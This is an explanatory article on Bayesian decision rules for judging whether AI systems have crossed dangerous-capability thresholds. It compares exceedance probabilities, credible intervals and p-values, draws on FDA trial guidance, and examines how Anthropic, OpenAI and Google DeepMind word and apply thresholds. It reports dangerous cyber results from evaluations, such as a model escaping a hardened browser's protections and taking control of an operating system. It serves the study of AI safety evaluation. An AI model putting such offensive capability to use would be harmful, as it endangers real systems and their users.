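# Declaring an AI capability threshold crossed when its posterior probability exceeds a cutoff

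## What the rule says and what it replaces

AI developers and government bodies test new AI systems for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Many of these tests check whether a system has reached a threshold, a level of capability above which the developer has promised extra safeguards. The evaluator sees only a limited number of attempts at a limited number of tasks, and a system may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the score is only an estimate of the system's true capability. The decision rule described here, which statisticians developed mainly for drug trials, declares the threshold crossed when the probability that the true capability lies above it, given the test results, is higher than a cutoff fixed in advance.

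Scores close to the threshold show why a rule is needed. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical benchmark on which 25% correct is the threshold for danger. A score of 75% would worry nearly everyone, but it is much harder to defend calling 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, because a rerun of the same test could easily reverse the order. The paper criticizes developers' safety frameworks for comparing a single score with a single threshold value, which leaves evaluators no principled way to settle close calls. It calls for "probabilistic judgment and decision criteria".

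They then propose estimating from the test results an interval that holds, for example, 95% of the probability for the true success rate, and checking whether it includes the threshold. They set no cutoff on the probability that the rate is above the threshold, and they don't try the criterion on a danger threshold. They introduce their first worked example as a test of whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but it compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in two fields, which were 47% on coding questions (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning questions (83% to 85%). Evaluators have therefore already computed the kind of distribution the rule needs for real AI systems, but the cutoff comes from medicine.

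### The terms and the rule

The *capability parameter*, θ (theta), is the unknown quantity that the evaluation estimates. On a benchmark, it might be the share of questions the system would answer correctly if the evaluator could repeat the test indefinitely. The *capability threshold*, τ (tau), is the value of θ above which the capability counts as reached. In the example above, τ is 25%.

Before the test, the evaluator writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ that expresses what is known so far. The *likelihood* connects θ to the results: for each possible value of θ, it gives the probability of results like those observed. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*, the distribution for θ once the results are in:

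p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

The *exceedance probability* is the part of the posterior that lies above τ. The *decision cutoff*, c, is a number between 0 and 1. The rule is then:

**Declare the threshold crossed when Pr(θ > τ | data) > c.**

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 independent questions and the prior is uniform, meaning it treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A system with 249 correct answers has an exceedance probability of about 0.48, and one with 251 has about 0.54. These probabilities are close because the two scores are nearly identical evidence, even though they fall on opposite sides of the 25% line. Both systems get the same verdict unless the cutoff c lies between 0.48 and 0.54.

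The rule still has a sharp edge, as does any procedure that ends in one of two verdicts. With c at 0.95, the edge falls between 272 and 273 correct answers out of 1,000, so the complaint about 24.9% and 25.1% could be made again about 27.2% and 27.3%. But the evaluator has now chosen where the edge falls, and it moves with the amount of evidence. A score of 30% gives an exceedance probability of about 0.74 if it means 6 correct answers out of 20, and of more than 0.999 if it means 300 out of 1,000. This matters for AI because long tasks are expensive. Luettgau and colleagues note that solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in computation, and they expect evaluations with fewer than 20 data points to become more common.

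Both simplifications in this arithmetic are open to objection. Luettgau and colleagues think a uniform prior is often hard to defend, since evaluators usually know how related models performed and how hard the questions are. They also fit hierarchical models to their data because questions come in related groups.

### Four readings of one score

Suppose a system answers 270 of the 1,000 questions correctly. An evaluator could compare that result with τ in at least four ways, which do not all lead to the same conclusion.

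| Procedure | Question behind it | Result for 270 out of 1,000, τ = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Point score against τ | Is the observed score above the line? | 27% is above 25%, so crossed |
| 95% credible interval | Does the range holding 95% of the posterior lie wholly on one side of τ? | 24.3% to 29.8%, so undecided |
| One-sided p-value | If θ were exactly τ, how often would a score this high or higher occur? | About 0.08, not significant at 0.05 |
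| Exceedance probability against c | Given the data and the prior, how probable is it that θ is above τ? | About 0.93, so crossed if c is 0.90 and not if c is 0.95 |

The point score measures how the system performed on a particular test. An evaluator who treats it as the system's true capability is in effect using a probability cutoff near one half, without having considered whether that cutoff is a sensible one to act on.

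The credible interval carries a cutoff of its own. If an interval leaves 2.5% of the posterior on each side, it can lie wholly above τ only when the exceedance probability is higher than 0.975. Checking the interval is therefore a version of the rule in which c is 0.975, and the number comes from the habit of drawing 95% intervals. Nobody chose it by weighing what a wrong verdict about a dangerous capability would cost. (Luettgau and colleagues often use a slightly different interval, the narrowest one that holds 95% of the posterior, for which the match is approximate.)

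The p-value is the easiest of the four to misread. It is a probability of the data under an assumption about θ, whereas the exceedance probability is a probability about θ given the data. A p-value of 0.08 therefore does not mean that there is an 8% chance that the system is below the threshold. In this example that chance is close to 8%, because with a uniform prior and plenty of data the p-value is close to one minus the exceedance probability. The two diverge when the prior is informative. If the evaluator adds to the prior 100 answers from a closely related earlier model, of which 20 were correct, the exceedance probability drops from 0.93 to about 0.86, while the p-value for the new test does not change.

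Whether that sensitivity is a merit depends on the prior. An evaluator with good evidence from earlier models can build it into the prior, but one who wants a particular verdict can choose a prior that favours it. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection of subjectivity by noting that the prior is explicit, so other researchers can criticise it. This response works only if the evaluator publishes the prior before the results come in. The evaluator also needs to publish the cutoff c in advance, because someone who has already seen a posterior probability of 0.93 decides the verdict by choosing between 0.90 and 0.95.

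### Showing a capability present and showing it absent

With c at 0.95, the system that scored 27% gets the verdict "not crossed", which means only that the evidence for crossing fell short of the evaluator's standard. Reporting that the capability is absent would be a serious mistake, because the same calculation gives a 93% probability that it is present.

Declaring a capability absent requires a separate standard. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure that the system lies at or below τ must require an exceedance probability below 0.05. On the 1,000-question benchmark, 273 or more correct answers support a claim of presence at that confidence level, 227 or fewer support a claim of absence, and scores from 228 to 272 support neither. The inconclusive range is far wider with fewer questions. With 20 questions and the same uniform prior, a claim of presence requires at least 9 correct answers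 and a claim of absence at most 1, so any score from 10% to 40% supports neither.

The evaluator still has to act on systems in that zone, and the cutoff c determines how. With a cutoff of 0.95, the evaluator treats every undecided system as below the threshold, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims danger. With a cutoff of 0.05, the evaluator treats nearly all of them as above it, and the burden falls on whoever claims safety. A developer that promises to apply safeguards "unless we can rule the capability out" has promised something close to the low cutoff. An evaluator who then applies the high one has changed the policy, even though the formula is the same.

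In hypothesis testing, a Type I error means rejecting a true null hypothesis, which is whatever the tester presumes until the evidence overturns it. If the null is that the capability θ is at or below the threshold τ, a Type I error means declaring the threshold crossed when it was not. If the null is that θ is above τ, a Type I error means clearing a system that has the capability. A promise to keep Type I errors below 5% can therefore protect the developer from needless safeguards or the public from an unguarded system, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing the null hypothesis.

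The terms *miss* and *false alarm* avoid this problem because their meanings don't depend on which hypothesis is the null. A miss is a failure to declare the threshold crossed when θ is above τ, so answering "undecided" about such a system is also a miss. A false alarm is a declaration that the threshold is crossed when θ is at or below τ.

### The rule in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects drug companies to state before a trial what result will count as success. Its guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the usual Bayesian criterion as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment effect across the patient population, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability needed to support a conclusion that the drug works. The rule for capability thresholds is the same,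 with θ in place of d and τ in place of a. For measures on which a lower value is better, the guidance gives Pr(d < a) > c.

Bayesian analysis of this kind has already supported regulatory approvals. The FDA cites as an example Rebyota, a product made from gut bacteria that prevents an intestinal infection from returning. The main analysis of its final-stage trial used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

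The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in early October 2026. Comments were due by 13 March (Federal Register, 2026), and CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance*, a listing for an event the FDA is to host on 14 October, still lists it as a draft. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) takes the main message to be that a company may use Bayesian methods but has to justify its success criterion and its prior, and work out beforehand how the design will perform.

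The FDA describes three ways of choosing the numbers in the criterion.

- **Calibration to an error rate.** The company sets c so that the trial would declare an ineffective drug effective no more than a stated share of the time, typically 2.5%, and for complicated designs it finds that value by simulation.
- **Direct reading of the probability.** If the prior is an accurate summary of what was known before the trial, a posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works leaves a 0.02 probability that it does not, and the company and the agency can ask whether that risk is small enough.
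- **Minimising expected loss.** The company puts a figure on the harm of approving a drug that fails and on the harm of turning down one that works, and chooses the criterion that makes the expected harm smallest.

None of the three transfers to AI without adjustment, and calibration is the most likely to mislead. In a drug trial, the 2.5% limit protects patients because it caps the chance of approving a useless medicine. If an evaluator uses the same limit in a capability test and keeps the absence of the capability as the null hypothesis, the limit caps the chance of a false alarm. The public's protection then depends on how often the test misses a capability that is present, which the limit does not control.

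The FDA points out that frequentists, who judge a procedure by how often it errs over many repetitions, count false positives among the cases where there is no true effect, while Bayesians count them among the cases where the trial has declared success. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose that 10 of every 100 AI systems tested are above τ, and that a rule catches all 10 but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 90. On average, it makes 14.5 declarations, of which 4.5 are wrong. The false positive rate is then 5% by the frequentist definition and 31% by the Bayesian one.

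## Turning a written capability threshold into a measurable quantity

The rule needs a defined quantity θ and a number τ. Developers' safety frameworks, which promise safeguards at given levels of capability, mostly describe those levels only in words. An evaluator has to turn that description into a quantity that a test can estimate before computing any exceedance probability, and the choices made in doing so can determine the verdict before any test is run.

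### How developers word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each field. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold needs them during development too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes a threshold from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

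| Developer | Capability | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain them and use them |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development |
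| Anthropic | Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | It gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
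| Google DeepMind, in Jackson and colleagues | Cybersecurity, uplift level 1 | It gives "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |

None of these definitions includes a probability or confidence level. Anthropic's policy doesn't give one anywhere for declaring a threshold crossed, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide.

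Some words in written thresholds act as loose probability cutoffs. Anthropic counts its automated-research threshold as met if, among other conditions, it can "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress and it is "plausible" that automation explains much of the doubling. One reader could take "plausible" to mean a 10% chance and another 40%. Anthropic has also changed the burden of proof between versions of its policy. In 2024 it began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, which amounts to a low cutoff. The current policy commits the company to discussing whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and "believes" could mean a probability of 55% or 99%.

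At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether it is adequate. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives regular briefings on the company's risk reports. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee.

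### How developers reached recent verdicts

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI described this in the model's system card as a precaution. Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards for that level, which a developer can do without believing that the model is above the threshold.

In August, after a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model, Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It cited the test results and expert judgement but gave no probability. It tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in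 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

OpenAI announced the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known flaws. It had also done much better than its predecessor on 20 recent, severe flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and had used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate expert-led work, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI based its conclusion on all these results together and did not say what score would have been enough. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far results on a browser and an operating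 system supported a claim about many others. OpenAI repeated the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026), issued on 3 September with the model's release as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI published no figure behind "cannot rule out", so any account of its cutoff is an interpretation. If r is the low cutoff for a claim of absence, being unable to rule the capability out means:

Pr(θ > τ | data) ≥ r

OpenAI paused work and added monitoring based on that statement, so its cutoff for those measures appears to have been the low number r. The formal designation took another 25 days and more evidence, which suggests a higher cutoff c for the label. If so, using two cutoffs was sensible, because a temporary pause is less disruptive than a lasting restriction and can rest on weaker evidence. But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied them consistently without knowing r and c. Taken literally, "cannot rule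 out" is true of almost every model, since finite testing rarely brings a probability to zero. A company that acts at 1% could use the same phrase as one that acts at 20%, although it would pause far more often.

Readers also can't tell from the phrase why the probability is high. If a system gets three answers right on the 20-question test described earlier, the probability stays high mostly because the test is short. OpenAI did attribute its August statement to strong performance, but publishing the probability and the number of tests it was based on would have let readers tell whether the model was strong or the evidence was limited.

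In June 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that the model met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. However, it also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and it introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk.

The two findings are compatible because the CB-2 threshold is about replacing a rare specialist. A model can make a well-funded team much faster even though the team still needs that specialist. If Anthropic had defined θ as the improvement in such a team's results, the same evidence might have supported declaring the threshold crossed.

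Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 wording on 26 May, two weeks before the system card appeared, to track the threat more closely. The new wording may well be better, but changing it so close to the verdict makes it hard for an outsider to tell how much of the result came from the tests and how much from the definition. A rule fixed in advance is supposed to prevent this.

### Choosing θ

One way for a model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is to automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". An evaluator has to make several decisions to turn this phrase into a quantity that a test can estimate.

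The evaluator first has to define the population of tasks, which here means specifying what kinds of computer network count as reasonably hardened. A success rate on 20 test networks is evidence about similar networks, but if the evaluator chose those 20 because they were easy to set up, it may be weak evidence about a hospital's or a bank's network. If the tasks are published, the model may also have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI built its set of 20 recent V8 flaws because of this concern about ExploitBench. The newer set measures something closer to the capability in the threshold, but chance affects its results more because it has only 20 flaws.

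The evaluator must next define success. An "end-to-end" operation might mean taking full control of a network, or reaching one protected file without setting off an alarm. The evaluator must also decide whether a run still counts if a person gave the model a hint. Partial credit yields more information per run, but a model that completes only the first eight steps of every ten-step attack would average 80% without ever breaking in.

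The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success (p = 10%), the chance of at least one success is 10% for one attempt and about 65% for ten. Which figure is relevant depends on the threat. The ten-attempt figure applies to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the one-attempt figure applies to an attacker whom the defenders would catch after a first failure.

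The parameter θ describes a model in a particular set-up, so it also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI's published Astra results came from a version with access for advanced security work, and the default product would have scored differently. Anthropic's early policy set the effort at 1% of computing power. In 2024 the company replaced that number with a requirement to match what likely adversaries would do. The newer standard fits the threat better, but two evaluators can interpret it differently, and one who puts in less effort than a real attacker will estimate the ability of a weaker system than the attacker would have.

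Finally, the evaluator chooses what form θ takes. A success rate is the simplest, and it suits thresholds about what a model can do alone. For thresholds about helping people, such as CB-1, a more natural choice is an uplift ratio, which compares people who have the model with people who don't:

θ = (success rate with the model) / (success rate without it)

The ratio of the two groups' success rates can mislead when the group without the model does well. If a quarter of that group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 4 even if everyone with the model succeeds, so a threshold of 5 would be impossible to cross. Using the difference in success rates avoids that ceiling, but it makes a rise from 1% to 4% look small even though the number of capable attackers has quadrupled.

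Uplift also depends on what the comparison group may use, and frameworks differ on this. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 gives, as an example of a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon's cyber threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, covers uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. Under Amazon's baseline, the measured uplift of an unchanged model shrinks as public tools improve, so a model that was above the threshold in January could be below it by December without being any less useful to an attacker. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it gets harder to reproduce each year, since few trial participants can now be kept to the habits and software of 2021.

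A third form is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The usual model has the success rate fall as tasks get longer:

Pr(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/θ)^b)

Here b is positive and sets how steeply success falls off as t increases, and the formula gives one half at t = θ. A time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, so it is more useful than a success rate for models that pass nearly everything. But if a developer is worried about a week-long intrusion that succeeds one time in ten, a 50% horizon does not directly measure that risk. The evaluator would have to infer it from the curve, often for tasks longer than any in the test.

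### One threshold, two verdicts

Here is a made-up example of how much these choices can matter. An evaluator runs a model against 20 test networks, with ten attempts at each. The model succeeds in 40 of the 200 attempts, with at least one success on 14 of the networks. The evaluator has set τ at 50% and the cutoff c at 0.95, and must decide whether the model can automate operations against reasonably hardened targets.

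| | θ as single-attempt success | θ as success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Average chance that one attempt at a network succeeds | Share of networks that the model breaks into at least once in ten attempts |
| Observed | 40 of 200, or 20% | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| Exceedance probability | Below 0.01 | About 0.96 |
| Verdict | Not crossed | Crossed |

The 0.96 figure assumes a uniform prior and treats the 20 networks as independent draws from the population. The single-attempt figure stays below 0.01 even after accounting for the tendency of attempts at the same network to succeed or fail together. Both are calculated correctly from the same 200 runs, and more testing would probably not reconcile them because they measure different things.

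The example holds τ at 50% while changing θ, which no evaluator should do. If every network were equally hard, a single-attempt success rate of about 6.7% would give a 50% chance of success within ten attempts. An evaluator who switched from the ten-attempt definition to the single-attempt one would therefore have to lower τ from 50% to about 6.7% to keep the same standard. But OpenAI's wording specifies neither θ nor τ, so two evaluators could each choose a θ that seems reasonable, pair it with a round τ, and reach opposite verdicts in good faith.

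In Anthropic's 2026 policy, the threshold for automated research depends on a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic warns in a footnote that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of that progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

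Suppose AI tools double every researcher's output, which speeds up algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year, while computing power still grows threefold. The combined yearly gain rises from 9-fold to 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate of progress because 27 is 9 to the power 1.5. With τ at 2, the model is at the threshold if θ is researcher productivity, but well short of it if θ is the rate of progress.

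The July revision also resolved an ambiguity over what to compare the rate of progress with. If AI tools offset a slowdown that would otherwise have halved the rate, it is twice what it would have been without them but the same as before. Under the earlier wording, an evaluator could have defended either comparison. Anthropic decided that this case would not count as crossing the threshold, because a steady trend gives less cause to expect the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

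### Where τ comes from

Even a well-chosen θ needs a τ that marks real danger. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that many cyber thresholds are only weakly connected to empirical evidence. Developers tend to base them on benchmarks alone or on narrow threat scenarios, and rarely on a detailed account of how an attack would unfold and how much an AI system would change it. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so people can tell when a model is getting close. The policies they compared include Anthropic's from 2025, which has since changed a good deal, but the OpenAI wording they quote is what OpenAI applied to Astra. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic makes the related complaint that OpenAI's document does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations.

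One older answer is to start from risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that developers decide how much risk would be too much and use that figure to help set capability thresholds. Capability thresholds would still guide most decisions, because risk is harder to estimate. In its simplest form the derivation is a short equation. Let n be the number of serious attacks that people attempt with the model each year, let k convert the model's success rate on the test into the added chance that an attempt succeeds, and let R be the highest acceptable number of extra successful attacks a year. Then:

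n × k × τ = R, so τ = R / (n × k)

With two attempts a year, k at 0.001 and a limit of one extra success in 2,000 years, τ is 25%. These inputs are invented, and τ is very sensitive to them. If k is really 0.003, τ should be about 8%, and if k is a third of 0.001, τ should be about 75%. An evaluator could spend months narrowing the estimate of θ to within three percentage points while τ remained uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. The exceedance probability would then look far more precise than it is, because the rule treats τ as known.

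Jackson and colleagues propose to handle that uncertainty with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables feeding into it. An analyst can combine test results, reports of real attacks and expert judgement in the same network, and update it as evidence arrives. They apply the method to AI-assisted phishing as an example, without offering a definitive threshold. The method usefully forces people to write down their assumptions, but it can't supply a missing measurement, and for rare catastrophes many of the probabilities would come from experts' guesses.

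Another response is to set lower thresholds below the dangerous one. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could help a team build a working biological weapon from start to finish, so the evidence always concerns parts of the process. This favours a verdict of "not crossed", because a developer can deny a crossing by pointing to a single gap but has to argue that every part is in place to declare one. The lower thresholds would apply to measures of individual parts, such as how much time a model saves on one difficult planning step or how often an expert has to correct its work. A developer can measure these directly and commit beforehand to a modest response at each threshold, such as closer monitoring or a larger study.

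Anthropic did something similar in 2024, when it turned its threshold for AI systems that can copy and sustain themselves into a "checkpoint", at which it would test further and prepare safeguards faster. For automated research, its current policy says it may make sense to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. The weakness of this idea is that it is hard to decide where to set the lower levels. In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic gave up a fixed sixfold safety buffer below its thresholds because it thought the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Similarly, somebody has to decide how much time saved on a planning step counts as a warning. A mistake at a lower level is less serious, because a false alarm leads to more testing and a model that is missed can still be caught at a higher threshold.

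## Computing the probability from evaluation results

Once evaluators have fixed θ and τ, they can compute the exceedance probability in one line of arithmetic if the attempts are independent. Often the attempts aren't independent, because evaluators run the same task several times and take many tasks from the same field. Ignoring this can produce a probability close to 0 or 1 when the evidence is inconclusive.

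### Twenty independent attempts

The following example is hypothetical, and later sections also use it. An evaluator gives an AI system one independent attempt at each of 20 tasks. The capability parameter θ is the system's success rate over the population of tasks from which the evaluator drew the 20. The threshold τ is 0.25, and the prior on θ is uniform.

The uniform prior belongs to the beta family, a set of distributions for unknown rates between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and the uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1). Every success adds 1 to a and every failure adds 1 to b, so after k successes in 20 attempts the posterior is Beta(k + 1, 21 − k). The part of it above the threshold equals a binomial probability:

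Pr(θ > 0.25 | k) = Pr(X ≤ k), where X ~ Binomial(21, 0.25)

Here X is the number of successes in 21 tries that each succeed with probability 0.25. A spreadsheet's cumulative binomial function gives the answer.

| Successes in 20 attempts (k) | Observed rate | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.57 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.74 |
| 8 | 40% | 0.94 |
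| 9 | 45% | 0.98 |

Near the threshold, a grader who changes one doubtful run from a failure to a success can raise the posterior probability from 0.57 to 0.74.

Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) made a closely related calculation for real AI systems in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*. They used six OpenAI models as reference points on a capability scale, started from a uniform prior, and computed the probability that another model lay in each gap between those points. With 50 questions, they placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely gap still had a probability of at least 65% for every model they tested, but with ten or fewer, the most likely gap for DeepSeek-R1 had a probability below 50%. Adding the probabilities of all the gaps above one reference model would give an exceedance probability, with τ set to that model's capability. Xiao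 and colleagues used the method to rank models and did not tie safeguards to the result.

### What the prior contributes

With τ at 0.25, a uniform prior puts a 75% probability on the system being above the threshold before the first attempt, so it isn't neutral about whether the threshold has been crossed. If similar systems have mostly failed at such tasks, the evaluator might instead choose Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and is equivalent to the uniform prior with eight failures added. After 3 successes in 20 attempts, the posterior is then Beta(4, 26), and the exceedance probability is about 0.05, compared with 0.19 under the uniform prior.

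| Prior | Before testing | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Beta(4, 8), the uniform prior plus an earlier system's 3 successes in 10 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

With 20 attempts, the choice of prior can determine whether an evaluator declares the threshold crossed. At a cutoff of 0.95, an evaluator with the uniform prior needs 9 successes, and one with a Beta(1, 9) prior needs 11. More data brings the two posterior probabilities closer together. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, they are about 0.95 and 0.90.

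Twenty attempts can produce only 21 different scores, so the evaluator can publish a table of the posterior probability for each score under several priors before running any tasks. Readers can then see which scores would make the verdict depend on the choice of prior.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

AI systems' outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators often run each task several times. These attempts are not independent, because they share the task's difficulty. If a system lacks a technique that the task requires, ten attempts will probably fail for the same reason, and the last nine add little to what the evaluator learned from the first. Luettgau and colleagues found that, across four AI models, most tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning, web search and other tools, had a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

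The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), measures how strong this pattern is. It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks, σ_b², as opposed to inconsistency on the same task, σ_w²:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

At ρ = 0, repeats are as good as new tasks. At ρ = 1, every attempt at a task gives the same result. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average score for n tasks with m attempts each, which a little algebra turns into a more useful form:

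Variance = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm) = [(σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first bracket on the right is the variance that nm independent attempts would have. Survey statisticians call the second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the *design effect*. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would provide the same information. For 10 tasks with 10 attempts each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 100 attempts provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

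If 30 of those 100 attempts succeed, an evaluator who treats them as independent gets an exceedance probability of about 0.88. The correction lowers this to close to 0.74, the probability for 6 successes in 20 independent attempts. More attempts at the same ten tasks would help little, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 20 independent ones. One attempt at each of 100 tasks would count as 100 independent attempts. In a similar example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with 400 attempts and far more variance between tasks than within them, using 100 tasks instead of 10 cuts the standard error by 68%.

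A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. With 64 attempts per question for most systems, Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. They consider a high value desirable because it means that a system behaves consistently. For an evaluator estimating an average success rate, it also means that repeated attempts at the same question add little information. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which uses 15 tasks with five attempts each, reports that intervals computed over single attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals that account for the grouping of attempts by task. That ratio corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3.

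### A hierarchical model step by step

The design effect accounts for one level of grouping, but the tasks themselves are also grouped. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of AI leaderboards, points out that software tasks from the same repository can share features that shift their results together. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, draws its tasks from only 12 repositories.

A hierarchical model describes every level at once. Statisticians have long used such models in other fields, and evaluators have begun to fit them to AI results. The following version is for a capability test in which each task i belongs to a domain d, such as web security or malware analysis.

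1. **Attempts within tasks.** Task i has its own success probability, p_i, and the number of successes in its m_i attempts follows Binomial(m_i, p_i).
2. **Tasks within domains.** The model works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The log-odds for a task are α_d + u_i, where α_d is the level of its domain and u_i is the task's own deviation, with distribution Normal(0, σ_task).
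3. **Domains within the whole test.** The domain levels α_d follow Normal(μ, σ_domain), where μ is the overall level.
4. **Priors.** The evaluator sets priors for μ, σ_task and σ_domain, and the data update all three along with the individual tasks and domains.
5. **Draws.** A program produces several thousand draws from the posterior. Each draw is one complete set of plausible values for every unknown in the model.
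6. **Counting.** The evaluator computes θ from each draw. The exceedance probability is the share of draws in which θ is above τ, so 3,720 out of 4,000 draws would give 0.93.

The link between levels produces *partial pooling*, meaning that each domain's estimate depends partly on its own results and partly on those of the other domains. The fewer results a domain has, the more its estimate depends on the others. Setting σ_domain to zero would treat all domains as identical, and setting it to a very large value would treat them as unrelated. Partial pooling uses the data to help estimate where σ_domain falls between these extremes.

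In the last step, θ is the average success rate over tasks, which can differ from the success rate of the typical task. Suppose μ is −1.5 and σ_task is 2, with no variation between domains. The typical task then has a success rate of 18%, but the average is about 28% because a minority of easy tasks raises it. If τ is 25%, an evaluator who converted μ into a percentage would wrongly place θ below the threshold. Pilditch (2026) avoids this mistake in *Knowing When to Stop*. His software for the UK AI Security Institute, optstop, fits a model of this kind to pass/fail results and reports the average success probability over the population of tasks.

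The priors in these models can favour one side of τ as strongly as a uniform prior does, though the log-odds scale makes this harder to see. Pilditch uses Normal(0, 1.5) as the default for the group-level mean, which puts about 77% of its probability on typical success rates above 25%. Luettgau and colleagues use Normal(0, 1) for the overall mean, which puts about 86% in that range. Both are reasonable for general benchmarks, where scores around one half are common. For a capability that AI systems have rarely shown, an evaluator should convert the prior to success rates and check how much of it lies above τ before using it.

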